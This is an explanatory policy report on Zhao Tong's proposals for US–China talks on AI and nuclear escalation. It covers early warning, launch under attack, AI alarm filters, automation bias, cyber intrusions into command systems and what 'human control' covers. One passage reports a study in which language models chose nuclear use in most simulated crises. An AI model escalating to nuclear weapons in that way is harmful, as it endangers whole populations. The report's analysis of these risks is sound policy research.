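# Zhao Tong's proposals for US–China dialogue on AI and nuclear escalation

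## Zhao Tong's work and the nuclear dispute behind it

Zhao Tong, who publishes in English as Tong Zhao, studies nuclear weapons policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington, and writes mostly about China and the United States. China is enlarging its nuclear arsenal, and the United States is working out how to respond. Zhao thinks each government misreads the other's intentions. He wants them to talk, chiefly to lower the risk of a war that neither wants. Artificial intelligence is part of this work, but not the largest part.

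### Career and writings

Zhao took a degree in physics and then a master's in international relations at Tsinghua University in Beijing, according to the Carnegie Endowment's profile, *Tong Zhao*. He also worked for the Beijing city government's foreign affairs office. In 2008 he went to Georgia Tech for a doctorate in science, technology and international affairs, having made only two brief trips abroad before. By 2021 he was a senior fellow at the Carnegie–Tsinghua Center for Global Policy in Beijing.

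Zhao seems to have moved to Washington gradually. He was still working in Beijing in February 2022, according to NSI's *Tong Zhao Biography* (2022). A year later he was a visiting researcher at Princeton who normally lived in Beijing, and Carnegie now lists him in Washington. His research covers deterrence, arms control, missile defence and hypersonic weapons, and he has written longer reports on China's missile submarines and the US–China dispute over missile defence.

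These are the writings and talks that matter most here:

- *Reducing the Risks of Nuclear Entanglement*, by Acton, Zhao and Li (September 2018). Entanglement is the mixing of nuclear and non-nuclear weapons or support systems, so that an attack on one can look like an attack on the other. The three urged China, Russia and the United States to start managing new technologies without waiting for political relations to improve.
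- *Why the United States Should Discuss Mutual Nuclear Vulnerability with China* (May 2022), on whether Washington should talk about a relationship in which neither side can disarm the other.
- *パーセプションギャップと米中関係* (February 2023), or "The perception gap and US–China relations", the Japanese edition of a paper for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, a group that works on nuclear risk.
- *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (July 2024), a long report on why China is building more weapons.
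- Sinica Podcast's *Carnegie's Zhao Tong on the Expansion of China's Nuclear Arsenal*, an interview of about seventy minutes, taped in June 2025.
- *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* (September 2026), which takes six areas of disagreement and makes recommendations on each.

Most of these concern nuclear policy. The exception is the February 2023 paper, which covers US–China misperception in general, with examples from disputes ranging from the Korean War to the origins of COVID-19. Zhao discusses AI in passages of broader work, and appears not to have published a paper, or given a talk or interview, devoted to AI and nuclear weapons. The introduction to the September 2026 paper covers first use, escalation, missile defence, outer space and the spread of nuclear weapons in the region, but does not mention AI. His ideas about AI come from an older dispute over warheads and intentions, and are hard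 to follow without it.

### From a warning to a launch order

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the name for the people, sensors, computers and links through which leaders learn of an attack, decide what to do, and send orders to nuclear forces. Details differ by country and much is secret, but the chain runs roughly like this:

1. Infrared sensors on satellites pick up the heat of missile engines. A US Air Force satellite first managed this in May 1963, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security.
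2. Radars on the ground track the incoming objects, and computers combine the data to estimate how many there are and where they will land.
3. Officers judge whether the alarm is real.
4. The leader hears their assessment and decides whether to retaliate, and when.
5. The order goes out with codes that prove it genuine. Crews check the codes and fire.

A missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, so a leader who wants to respond before it lands has minutes to decide.

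For decades China kept its warheads in storage, apart from the missiles, so it would have taken hours or even days to retaliate after an attack. In announcing a seminar by Zhao, Princeton's programme describes evidence that China is now building the satellites and radars it would need for launch under attack, which means firing after detecting an attack but before it arrives. The change is far from complete. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Kristensen and Korda (2026) judge that the vast majority of Chinese warheads remain in storage and that perhaps 34 at most are with operational forces.

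In a short passage in the same chapter, Kristensen and Korda say AI now clearly contributes to many NC3 systems. Given the secrecy, they say they are only assuming that it is mainly used for support, such as predicting when equipment will need maintenance, training crews and routine monitoring, and not for targeting, launch authority or advising leaders in a crisis.

### No first use and mutual vulnerability

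No first use is a pledge never to be the first to use nuclear weapons in a conflict. China made it in 1964, the year of its first nuclear test, and a government white paper repeated it in November 2025. The United States makes no such pledge and keeps the option of using nuclear weapons first in extreme circumstances, when its vital interests or those of its allies are at stake.

American officials have publicly doubted China's no-first-use pledge. In 2021 Admiral Charles Richard, then head of US Strategic Command, said he could drive a truck through it. But Cheng (2025) reviewed Chinese military writings and deployments in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, a study for a research centre at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, and concluded that China still appears to follow the policy in doctrine and in practice. Cheng also points to a 2004 text on missile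 force campaigns, which suggests that China might consider first use if its leadership's survival were threatened. Outsiders cannot settle the question, because the pledge concerns what a few people would do in circumstances that have never arisen.

Under mutual vulnerability, each side could still retaliate with nuclear weapons after being struck, and both accept this. China has sought the ability to retaliate for decades. This "second-strike capability" requires a force that can survive an attempt to destroy it and still do terrible damage in return. Zhao reports that Chinese nuclear experts think mutual vulnerability stabilizes both the arms race and any crisis. The reasoning is that if neither side can disarm the other, extra weapons gain little and shooting first gains nothing.

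The problem is with the second half, acceptance. US policymakers value "damage limitation", the ability to reduce the harm an enemy's retaliation would do. Washington regards this as ordinary prudence for a country with the means to do it, but to Beijing it looks like preparation to fight and win a nuclear war. American academic debates about "nuclear primacy", the ability to disarm an opponent outright, have reinforced that impression.

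Zhao observes that Chinese and American strategists judge nuclear aggressiveness by different standards, each of which favors the side using it. Chinese analysts ask whether a state would use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear threats and whether it seeks military victory through nuclear war. On both counts they find the United States the aggressive party. American strategists expect any nuclear power to use its weapons to coerce, so they worry about China, whose arsenal they see growing quickly and without explanation.

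### How far China's arsenal has grown

Kristensen and Korda put China's arsenal at about 620 warheads in January 2026, up from about 600 a year earlier. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) give approximately 600 in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, published that July in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The same two experts lead both estimates, so the difference probably means little, but the arsenal has clearly grown since 2020. According to Cheng, the Pentagon's estimate rose from 200 warheads that year to 600 in 2024, with a projection of 1,000 by 2030.

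The United States has about 3,700 stockpiled warheads, six times as many as China. This figure is derived from SIPRI's estimates that the United States and Russia together hold about 83 per cent of the world's 9,745 stockpiled warheads, or some 8,100, and that Russia holds about 4,400 of these. Breaking Defense (2025) gave a higher US total of 5,177 for January 2025, which includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. Even if China passes 1,000 warheads by 2030, it will have about a quarter of the current US stockpile, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

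Kristensen and Korda estimate that China already has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia, and the Pentagon believes it has loaded more than 100 missiles into three new fields of silos. The number of silos suggests that China is racing to catch up, but it still has far fewer warheads than those two countries. China says in the white paper that Liang (2026) reported on for *Arms Control Today* that it keeps its forces at the minimum its security requires.

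One explanation for the growth of China's nuclear force is that China is protecting its ability to retaliate from better American missile defences and more accurate weapons. Zhang (2026) makes a version of this argument in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, saying that the force has always followed the leadership's judgement about who the main adversary is, and that China is now applying an old strategy to a new adversary. Others think China is becoming more aggressive and relying more on nuclear first use.

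Zhao accepts neither view entirely and thinks the main causes are political, for four reasons. First, American improvements have been gradual, and China did not expand its forces much after Ronald Reagan announced a missile shield in 1983 or after George W. Bush left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, so something else must explain the sudden expansion. Second, silos are a poor answer to missile defence, because decoys or more manoeuvrable missiles would counter it for less money. Third, shortly before foreign researchers found the silos, senior Chinese experts, including some in the military, were saying that the deterrent was largely credible. Fourth, when the discovery was reported, state media called the silos windmills, whereas a government responding to an American threat would have had good reason to say that it was doing so.

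These arguments are not equally strong. The second counts against missile defence as the motive but not against fear of a disarming attack, because Zhao grants that many silos make it harder to destroy the whole force in a first strike. The experts' surprise is better evidence. It suggests that the decision came from the top, outside the usual channels, although Zhao's account of their views rests partly on private conversations that readers cannot check.

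In Zhao's account, China's leaders wanted status as well as security. Every Chinese leader since Mao has valued nuclear weapons for the respect they bring. Xi Jinping expected relations with Washington to get worse, and came to believe that a larger arsenal would push the United States to accept China's rise and live peacefully with it. Zhao sees both insecurity and ambition in this, and doubts that anyone worked out in detail what the new weapons were for.

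### Why Beijing refuses arms control talks

In public, Beijing has long argued that the countries with far larger arsenals should cut theirs first. Zhao's explanation goes further, and begins with the different ways the two governments use the phrase "strategic stability". In Western usage it means that neither side has reason to build more weapons or to fire first. Chinese leaders use it for the health of the whole relationship, which to them means above all that Washington accepts the legitimacy of China's political system, coexists with it peacefully and respects what Beijing calls its core interests. They have told American officials who propose nuclear talks that the political relationship must be repaired first.

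If Zhao is right about the reasons for the buildup, Beijing's refusal is fairly easy to understand. It expects the weapons to help bring about American acceptance, and agreeing to a limit would mean bargaining them away before they had achieved that. But Washington sees the same weapons as a reason for more distrust.

This stems from what Zhao calls a perception gap, a lasting difference between what one state intends and what the other believes it intends. He distinguishes this from propaganda, which the propagandist knows is false. In a perception gap, each side sincerely believes its own account and thinks the other is deliberately lying. Zhao's example is the allegation that American-funded laboratories in Ukraine did illegal research on biological weapons. Most Chinese people, including most of the security experts he has talked to, seem to believe it. Most Americans believe that Russia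 made the story up and China knowingly spread it. Beijing therefore sees Washington's denials as a cover-up, and Washington sees Beijing's calls for an international investigation as bad faith.

Over many disputes, this weakens the case for talking at all. If the other side's conduct comes from a fixed national culture or the nature of its political system, persuasion is pointless and only strength will count. Zhao finds a version of that conclusion in both Washington and Beijing. His evidence for what Chinese elites privately think again comes largely from his own conversations, which makes it valuable but hard to test.

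His view of the remedy has shifted somewhat. In their 2018 article, Zhao, Acton and Li wanted work on new technologies to go ahead whatever the state of politics. By 2024 Zhao thought it increasingly hard to separate nuclear stability from the wider rivalry, and wanted the two governments to address the political roots as well. In 2026 he saw little prospect of formal arms control agreements in the foreseeable future and put more weight on what each side could do to restrain and explain itself.

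### Inadvertent escalation

Zhao worries most about a war that neither government sets out to fight. Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side's action moves a conflict closer to nuclear use, though that side neither intended nor expected this effect. Suppose that in a war over Taiwan the United States bombs a Chinese missile base, intending only to stop conventional attacks on its ships. The base also houses nuclear missiles, so Beijing concludes that its deterrent is under attack and readies the rest of its nuclear force.

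An accidental launch is different because no one with authority orders it. A technical fault or a mistake during an exercise sends off the missile. In deliberate first use, a leader knowingly chooses to use nuclear weapons, for instance by ordering a strike on a naval base to force a halt to a conventional war that is being lost. Real cases can combine accident and intent, as when a leader deliberately orders retaliation because a faulty sensor has falsely indicated an attack.

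The Taiwan example depends on entanglement, and China has weapons that fit it. The DF-26, an intermediate-range missile, can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and an opponent watching one leave its garage may not know which it has. American analysts tend to assume that China mixes its nuclear and conventional forces on purpose, according to work by the political scientist David Logan that Cheng cites, while Chinese analysts often don't make that assumption.

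## How AI could turn misperception into nuclear escalation

The DF-26 would be a problem without any AI. An American officer's guess about what one is carrying will depend partly on what that officer already believes about China. The argument that AI makes such guesses more dangerous has four premises:

- Each government expects the other to start the fighting. Zhao holds this, and so do many others.
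- Outsiders find nuclear forces hard to read, and nuclear and conventional systems overlap. Zhao holds this too.
- Leaders will have less time to decide. Zhao has made this point about China since 2015.
- AI is entering the systems that give warning, interpret it and carry out attacks. This comes mainly from other writers.

Zhao's warnings about launch under attack would apply even without AI. AI adds another way for a mistaken belief to reach the person who gives a launch order.

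### Different fears, overlapping forces

Zhao wrote in September 2026 that widening perception gaps, more than deliberate strategy, increasingly shape the nuclear relationship. The two sides fear different things. *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Levite, Lyu and colleagues, 2021), a joint study by Carnegie and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, reports that China mainly fears an American first strike on its deterrent. Washington mainly worries that China will use force against its neighbours, several of them US allies, and that its growing power will stop the United States from defending them. American planners expect China to start a war, but an opening nuclear strike is not their chief concern. Beijing therefore has more reason than Washington does to read an ambiguous signal as the start of a disarming attack.

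Secrecy makes the signals harder to read. Zhao has written that many top Chinese officials and experts do not know the government's nuclear strategy, according to Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted*. If so, even a well-placed Chinese expert may be unable to tell an American what a new silo field is for.

Conventional and nuclear systems are becoming more entangled in both countries. The Pentagon is linking sensors and communications across all its services, and Levite and colleagues cite American officials who expect the new network to be "intertwined" with NC3, the command system for nuclear forces. China may already use one command system for both its conventional and nuclear missiles.

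### Launch under attack

In a defence white paper of May 2015, China said for the first time that it wanted to improve "strategic early warning" for its nuclear forces. Two days later, in *Strategic Warning and China's Nuclear Posture*, Zhao (2015) wrote that this could mean satellites and radars like America's, sensors for a future missile defence, or just a closer watch on an enemy's preparations for war. He was most concerned that it might lead to launch under attack, which he called launch on warning.

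Zhao could see why China might want to launch its missiles on warning of an attack. An enemy cannot destroy missiles that have already left, and Beijing worried about American missile defences and precise conventional weapons. But missiles from the United States would arrive within half an hour, and those from submarines would arrive sooner. Allowing for the time needed to carry out a launch order, Zhao estimated that China's leaders would have at most 15 minutes to decide. A false alarm in that time could start a nuclear war.

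Launch under attack would also make China's no-first-use pledge harder to keep. Chinese sensors might detect incoming missiles when nobody can tell whether the warheads are nuclear, or whether the target is a nuclear base or the conventional unit next to it. If China launched nuclear weapons in response and the attack turned out to be conventional, China would have used nuclear weapons first. The posture might also require China to keep warheads on its missiles in peacetime, which would raise the risk of an accidental or unauthorized launch.

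Zhao's best suggestion in 2015 was that China respond to a warning of attack by scattering its truck-mounted missiles, or sending some of them into deep tunnels, instead of firing. That would protect part of the force, and if the alarm were false, China would have done little more than move missiles unnecessarily. He also suggested that China could at least reserve launch under attack for a serious crisis. This seems weaker, because people are most likely to believe an alarm in a crisis, and fitting warheads to missiles then could look to Washington like preparation for an attack.

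By 2020, when Carnegie Endowment published *Modernizing Without Destabilizing*, the posture had begun to influence some Chinese experts. Five years later, in the *Foreign Policy* article *China May Be Changing Its Nuclear Strategy*, Zhao (2025) argued that China might now be building what the posture requires. In the opening lines, which Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 8/7/25* (2025) reprinted, he called the posture "one of the Cold War's most dangerous nuclear practices". He described much the same dangers as in 2015 (pressure on leaders, misread threats and unintended escalation), but the evidence of construction was new.

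In February 2026 Zhao gave a talk on how the posture might work in practice. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security announced that the talk would cover the difficulties that geography and emerging technologies create for China, and how adversaries might respond.

Logan and Saunders (2025), in *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, a study for a Pentagon agency, find that China already has everything it needs for a "rudimentary" launch-on-warning posture, including sensors that can track an incoming strike. But most Chinese warheads are probably still in storage, so Beijing could launch only a small part of its arsenal on warning today.

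### Using AI to sort real alarms from false ones

Under a rule called dual phenomenology, the US military requires two different kinds of sensor, mainly infrared satellites and radars, to report an attack before a retaliatory launch. This guards against false alarms because whatever causes a false alarm in one kind of sensor is unlikely to cause one in the other.

China has built both kinds of sensor but has probably not adopted the rule, according to the Jamestown Foundation article *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026). Chinese military researchers are working on data fusion, in which software combines measurements from many sensors into a single assessment. Several Chinese analysts believe AI can improve the data, separate real alarms from false ones and give leaders more time.

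Fusing data from several sensors reduces the effect of an error in any one of them, keeps the system working if one fails, and produces an answer sooner. But an officer who sees only the combined result may not know whether the satellite and the radar each detected missiles, or whether a strong signal from one made up for a doubtful signal from the other.

Richter and Tom also find signs that the Chinese military worries more about reacting too slowly than about reacting to a false alarm. They cite a 2018 review of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI. It found that the writers worried mainly about missed detections, unlike American military analysts. More recently, China's National Defense University praised a missile force researcher for removing security measures that slowed down command. But in 2021 an expert writing in the military's newspaper cited false alarms from 1980 and 1983 as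 a warning against automated retaliation, and Richter and Tom think China is unlikely to have an automated retaliation system.

Richter and Tom admit that outsiders cannot be confident about China's launch rules. Much of their evidence comes from engineering journals, where engineers can be expected to propose engineering solutions. A rule requiring two sensors to agree might exist without appearing there. They say they would be more inclined to believe such a rule exists if they saw separate algorithms for each type of sensor, proof that the combined sensor assessment is only advisory, or more discussion by Chinese leaders of false alarms. They have found little of this so far.

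### Why a good filter can still be wrong

Even a very accurate filter can mislead, because real attacks are so rare. The numbers here are only an illustration and describe no actual system. Suppose 1 alert in 100,000 is a real attack. An AI filter confirms 99 per cent of real attacks and wrongly confirms 0.1 per cent of false alerts. Out of 10 million alerts:

- 100 are real, and the filter confirms 99 of them.
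- 9,999,900 are false, and the filter confirms about 10,000 of them.
- The chance that a confirmed alert is real is 99 ÷ (99 + 10,000), or about 1 per cent.

The filter is useful because it screens out 99.9 per cent of the false alerts. But someone who knows it catches 99 per cent of attacks may mistakenly conclude that a confirmed alert is 99 per cent certain to be real.

This calculation does not include a second sensor. If a radar check had the same error rates as the filter, and its errors were independent of the filter's, it would confirm about 98 of the 99 real attacks and only about 10 of the 10,000 false alarms. An alert that passed both checks would then be real about 91 per cent of the time. But if the same software judged both signals and made the same mistake twice, the second check would add almost nothing.

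It also leaves out how a crisis could change the odds that an alert is real. If 1 alert in 100 were real, a single confirmation from the same filter would be right about 91 per cent of the time. But nobody knows the true proportion during a crisis, and false alerts may multiply as both sides move forces and jam each other's sensors. Leaders have to make their own estimate of how likely an attack is, and a perception gap can distort it. A leader convinced that Washington wants to disarm China will find a confirmed alert far more believable than a leader who isn't.

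No one can properly measure the filter's error rates either. There are no recorded nuclear attacks to train it on, so engineers would have to use simulated ones, as Horowitz (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon until 2024, also worries about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement or other evidence. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, correctly judged that it was malfunctioning. An officer who had learned to trust the machine might have passed the alarm on.

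The experimental evidence for automation bias is fairly strong, though it doesn't come from nuclear crews. Horowitz cites work by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, who gave some participants in a monitoring task a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Participants without the aid did better. Those with it missed events it didn't flag, and followed its advice even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it. Horowitz also attributes the Patriot air defence system's attacks on friendly aircraft in 2003 to misplaced confidence in its ability to tell friend from foe.

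People can also trust a machine too little. Horowitz expects overconfidence in a new technology to give way to a "trust gap", in which the machine has improved but users still doubt it. A faster warning system might give a leader time to discover that an alarm was false, but only if people trusted the system enough to use it.

### When spying looks like preparation for an attack

A false alarm could start with a cyber intrusion as well as with a missile sensor. Levite and colleagues spent four years studying what might happen if the United States or China found the other's hackers inside its nuclear command, control and communications systems (NC3). The seven named authors consulted other experts from both countries, including Zhao, who was one of fourteen on the Chinese side. The findings and proposals are the group's.

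A government has good reason to spy on a rival's NC3, because it might learn that an attack is coming or be reassured that none is. But copying data from a system takes largely the same access as disabling it. As a veteran cyber operator quoted in the study put it, "when you are in, you are in". Whoever finds an intruder has to work out quickly who it is, what it has accessed and what it plans to do next. In a crisis, the victim may conclude that a strike is coming and that its own weapons will soon be useless.

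Each side is likely to misjudge intrusions in its own way. American officials have talked about stopping missiles "left of launch", meaning before they take off, so China could take any intrusion as an attempt to do that. Chinese experts assume Washington knows that China's arsenal is too small to disarm the United States, so they may underestimate how alarming Chinese spying would look.

The group was most concerned about four situations:

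1. Hackers spy inside the core of a rival's NC3.
2. They spy on something connected to it, such as a power supply or a satellite with both nuclear and conventional uses, perhaps without knowing about the nuclear connection.
3. They attack such a shared system for conventional reasons and damage the nuclear side, or appear to.
4. Nobody has attacked, but a frightened government mistakes a fault or human error for a cyberattack.

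Levite and colleagues think the last situation will become more likely as AI enters NC3. They also see a possible vicious circle, in which a state that has lost confidence in its command system compensates by adding AI or letting local commanders decide on a launch. They consider consequences ranging from an arms race to unauthorized use and nuclear war. A third party could make any of this worse by posing as China or the United States. Russian hackers have reportedly hijacked Iranian tools and, in their attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics, planted false clues pointing to North Korea.

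The study describes the mechanisms carefully but provides no basis for estimating how likely they are. It relies on public information and describes no case in which an intrusion into NC3 caused a nuclear alert.

The group explored four commitments that the two governments could make:

| Commitment | What it would involve | Views within the group |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out of core NC3 | No cyber intrusions, even to spy. The two sides could agree on a general description of what is off limits, exchange lists, or tell each other when they find an intruder and expect it to withdraw. The promise might apply only in peacetime. | Chinese experts generally in favour. Most Americans thought it unwise or impractical. |
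| Require approval from the top | Only the authority that can order nuclear use could order an attack on nuclear weapons or NC3, including a cyberattack. | No clear national split |
| Leave key satellites alone | No attacks, or no cyberattacks, on satellites that provide early warning or serve other strategic purposes. | No clear national split |
| Control third parties | Each government would restrain hackers who work for it, operate from its territory or use its tools, and allies it can influence. | Americans in favour. Chinese experts doubted that it was feasible. |

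The Americans objected to the first commitment because they assumed China would start any war, and they did not want to give up a way of limiting what China could do next. They also doubted China would keep such a promise, and neither side could easily check whether the other was complying.

Other measures need no agreement. Each government could review its own cyber operations for their political, technical, operational, intelligence and legal risks before approving them. Levite and colleagues also suggest isolating nuclear systems from other networks, adding backup power and communications, and running exercises to see how a planned intrusion might go wrong. The two countries could also reassure each other that they were not moving towards faster launches. All the participants wanted talks on cyber risks to NC3 to begin quickly, and they listed existing channels the two countries could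 use, including the defence ministries' hotline.

The proposals for internal review look the most practical. A president or party leader who has to approve an intrusion will at least have heard what might go wrong, and the reviews don't require the other side to believe any promise. But they don't help the country that discovers the intrusion.

### Confidence in the ability to retaliate

AI could also help an attacker find an opponent's nuclear weapons. Drones, along with software that combines data from many sensors, might track mobile missile launchers almost continuously, and better analysis of underwater sensor data might expose submarines. A country that relied on these weapons for retaliation could then feel pressure to use them early in a crisis.

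Horowitz describes this danger but doubts it is close. An attacker would need to find launchers across a large country at the same moment, pass their positions to its weapons and hit them before they moved, all while the other side tried to hide them. Tracking submarines would require advances in batteries and electronics as well as AI. He adds that armed forces want systems that work and leaders want to keep control over nuclear use, so neither has much reason to install unreliable software.

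Horowitz expects a state's willingness to adopt a risky AI system to depend heavily on how confident it is that it could retaliate after a first strike. A confident state has little to gain from such a system, while one that fears being disarmed may accept the risk for the sake of speed. He suggests that North Korea or Pakistan might be tempted, but admits that there is too little evidence to test the idea.

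China is hard to place on this scale. Its senior experts seemed confident in its deterrent before the new silos came to light, yet it is also preparing for launch under attack. If Horowitz is right, a larger Chinese force that is harder to destroy could make Beijing less willing to take risks with AI. American acceptance of mutual vulnerability, which Zhao has long wanted the two countries to discuss, would then also help somewhat to reduce AI risks.

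But a confident government that would never automate a launch might still make the mistake of buying an alarm filter, because a filter looks like a safety measure. Horowitz himself thinks a technology is most dangerous in its early years, when users trust it more than they should.

### Likelier dangers than a machine that launches

In AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), Singer argues that researchers have spent too much effort on the possibility of AI launching nuclear weapons. He gives little weight to a King's College London study in which language models turned to nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated crises, because no government is likely to give a model that choice. Political leaders do not delegate the most important decision of their lives, and China reserves it for the chairman of the Central Military Commission. Singer also cites a review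 of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

This is persuasive about who gives the order but less informative about what that person knows when giving it. A leader who would never ask a chatbot whether to launch might still act on an alarm that software had confirmed, perhaps without knowing that software was involved. The review of Chinese requests does not rule this out, since a project to recognize missiles might not count as one about nuclear decisions, and the most secret work may never appear in a published request.

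Singer thinks AI is already making war more likely in three other ways. Governments believe that falling behind in AI could mean losing permanently, so they race each other and feel less secure. Fakes and faulty analysis can mislead them, and American and Pakistani leaders have already reacted to AI-generated images. AI also helps to guide hypersonic glide weapons, which manoeuvre around defences. Singer says these weapons could cut decision time from 15–30 minutes to less than ten, and would rather governments regulated them than pursued symbolic promises about AI.

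Much of this supports the wider argument about misperception, especially Zhao's concern about time. The estimate of less than ten minutes probably applies best to radar. Infrared satellites should still detect the glider's launch because it rides on a rocket, but ground radars may detect it late. A country that requires confirmation from both would then have to wait through most of the flight.

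## From a shared principle to working rules: what Zhao proposes

Zhao's clearest proposal on AI takes up only a few paragraphs of *Underlying Challenges and Near-Term Opportunities for Engaging China* (2024), an article in the January/February issue of *Arms Control Today*. China was refusing specific limits on its forces, so he thought other governments should stop opening with proposals for such limits and first ask Beijing to endorse broad principles. His main example was human control, the principle that people, not AI, decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

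### Principle first, rules afterwards

The proposal has three steps:

1. China's leaders publicly support a general principle.
2. Chinese officials and policy experts can then discuss the subject with foreigners in more detail.
3. Together they work out specific rules, including how much human oversight is enough in practice.

Zhao had reasons to expect Beijing to take the first step. China wanted a reputation as a responsible leader on AI, and human oversight already had considerable support in Chinese policy circles. Before the November 2023 summit in San Francisco, the press predicted that Xi and Joe Biden would jointly announce a commitment to it, but they did so only a year later.

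The order also suits the way Xi governs. In *China and America Are Courting Nuclear Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs, May 2026), Zhao wrote that Chinese generals are so afraid of seeming disloyal that they avoid backing risky ideas such as arms control talks. An official who wouldn't dare to propose rules for nuclear AI might safely discuss how to carry out a principle Xi has already endorsed.

Zhao's approach could easily fail at the step from principle to rules. A government can endorse a principle, enjoy the credit and stop there. Zhao says in his July 2024 report on the politics of the buildup that Chinese diplomats have become more inclined to reject codes of conduct, which they think the West can manipulate, and to insist on legally binding treaties. But rules about software inside a secret command system would be very hard to verify, so they would probably have to be informal, which those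 diplomats dislike.

### Three subjects for the talks

Zhao names three subjects for talks on AI: safety protocols, fail-safe mechanisms and realistic simulations for decision-makers. He covers them in a single sentence and sets no agenda, but a reader can infer some of what each meeting would have to settle.

Safety protocols are rules for testing a system and then using it. The negotiators would first have to decide which systems need them, because software that predicts when a radar will need repairs is less dangerous than software that judges whether a missile is real. Then they would have to agree on the tests, who may alter the software once it has passed, and whether an officer reading an alert must know that AI helped produce it. Neither military is likely to show the other its warning software. But *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape*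 (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, points out that much of this technology has commercial origins. Some of the standards and testing practices are therefore already public, and an agreement could refer to them.

A fail-safe mechanism determines what happens when part of a system breaks. Most machines can safely stop, but nuclear command systems are harder because a government also wants to be able to retaliate after an attack has destroyed some of its sensors and communications. The two sides would need to agree on defaults, for instance that a lost connection or conflicting sensor readings must never advance a launch order. They might also discuss whether to tell each other about malfunctions. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) suggests automated "firebreaks" that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear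 escalation. Someone would still have to define those actions in advance, which may be the hardest part.

The simulations would show decision-makers how AI can help them and how it can mislead them. Organizers would have to decide whether leaders themselves take part, since leaders may never hear what their staff learned. They would also have to choose between national and joint exercises. In a national exercise, players could use something close to the real software, which could present a false alarm with high confidence without the players being told it was false. A joint exercise would need invented systems, but it could reveal misunderstandings that neither side would find alone. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a private US–China crisis simulation in which the Americans thought they were signalling restraint, but the Chinese saw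 preparations for combat. One exercise can't show how common such mistakes are, but it does show why the two sides might want to hold joint exercises.

### What "human control" covers

Governments can agree on the principle of human control while meaning different things by it. The four cases below, which are original to this report, test how far the principle applies. Zhao has neither proposed nor endorsed them.

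| Case | Does the bare principle cover it? | A rule that might help |
|---|---|---|
| Software detects an attack and launches missiles by itself. | Yes. It forbids this. | Allow no automatic link between warning and launch. |
| A leader orders retaliation after an AI filter confirms an alarm. | Only in form, because a person gives the order. | Show the leader what each sensor detected. |
| A leader chooses from options that AI has ranked. | Only in form, because a person makes the choice. | Always include waiting, and have planners prepare a separate list without AI. |
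| An AI-guided conventional strike hits missiles that can carry nuclear warheads. | No. The attacker has not decided to use nuclear weapons. | Require approval from the top before striking such missiles. |

Automatic launch is the easiest case. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* calls the later statement by Biden and Xi "low-hanging fruit", since leaders were unlikely to give up that decision anyway. But suppose a leader who fears dying in a first strike switches on a system that will launch if it later loses contact with the capital. A person has made a decision, but hours beforehand and without knowing what would happen. The principle alone doesn't settle whether that is human control.

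When software filters warnings or ranks options, a person still decides, but the software has influenced what that person believes or considers. As the earlier illustration showed, most of the alerts that a very accurate filter confirms can still be false. A leader who launched in response to a false alert would have complied with the principle. Ranked options can mislead less obviously. Kimball worries that commanders under pressure will receive menus of responses that leave out more creative solutions. If the menu lists three kinds of strike but not waiting ten minutes, the leader may not think of waiting.

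Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, describes a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgement in authorizing or executing a nuclear launch. Authorization and execution both come after software has filtered the warning information or drawn up the list of response options.

The principle does not cover the conventional strike in the earlier Taiwan example. AI could have picked out the missile base for an American commander to bomb, and Xi could order nuclear retaliation without consulting any software. The result would be a nuclear war in which humans had made every nuclear decision. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) treats AI in non-nuclear weapons as a separate risk from AI in nuclear command and control. Negotiators who discuss only the second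 risk could miss this danger.

Zhao's plan to define adequate human oversight would help when AI filters warnings or ranks options, because both concern how a person reaches a nuclear decision. Conventional strikes also need rules about which targets can be attacked. One possible rule is the 2021 cyber study's proposal that only the highest authority may order attacks on nuclear forces, but commanders could follow it only if they knew which missiles were nuclear.

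In July 2026, Zhao joined a panel at the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War, held in Rome and nearby Castel Gandolfo. An account by the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN, 2026) doesn't report his remarks, but it summarizes the assembly's declaration, which calls for meaningful human control and a treaty against reckless use of AI in nuclear command, control and launch systems. More than a dozen laureates signed the declaration, according to *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin, 2026). The declaration is not evidence of Zhao's own view, and his 2024 article does not propose an AI treaty.

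Zhao's *Foreign Affairs* article does not mention AI, but his introduction to *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* includes the question of how to put high-level principles into practice. The 2024 article still appears to be his fullest statement on AI talks.

### Officials, officers and outside experts

The November 2023 summit followed the first US–China consultation on arms control in several years. Zhao argued that such meetings would achieve nothing unless China sent defence policy officials, and ideally military officers, as well as the usual diplomats. This seems especially important for AI, because a diplomat can affirm human control without knowing what appears on the screen in a command post.

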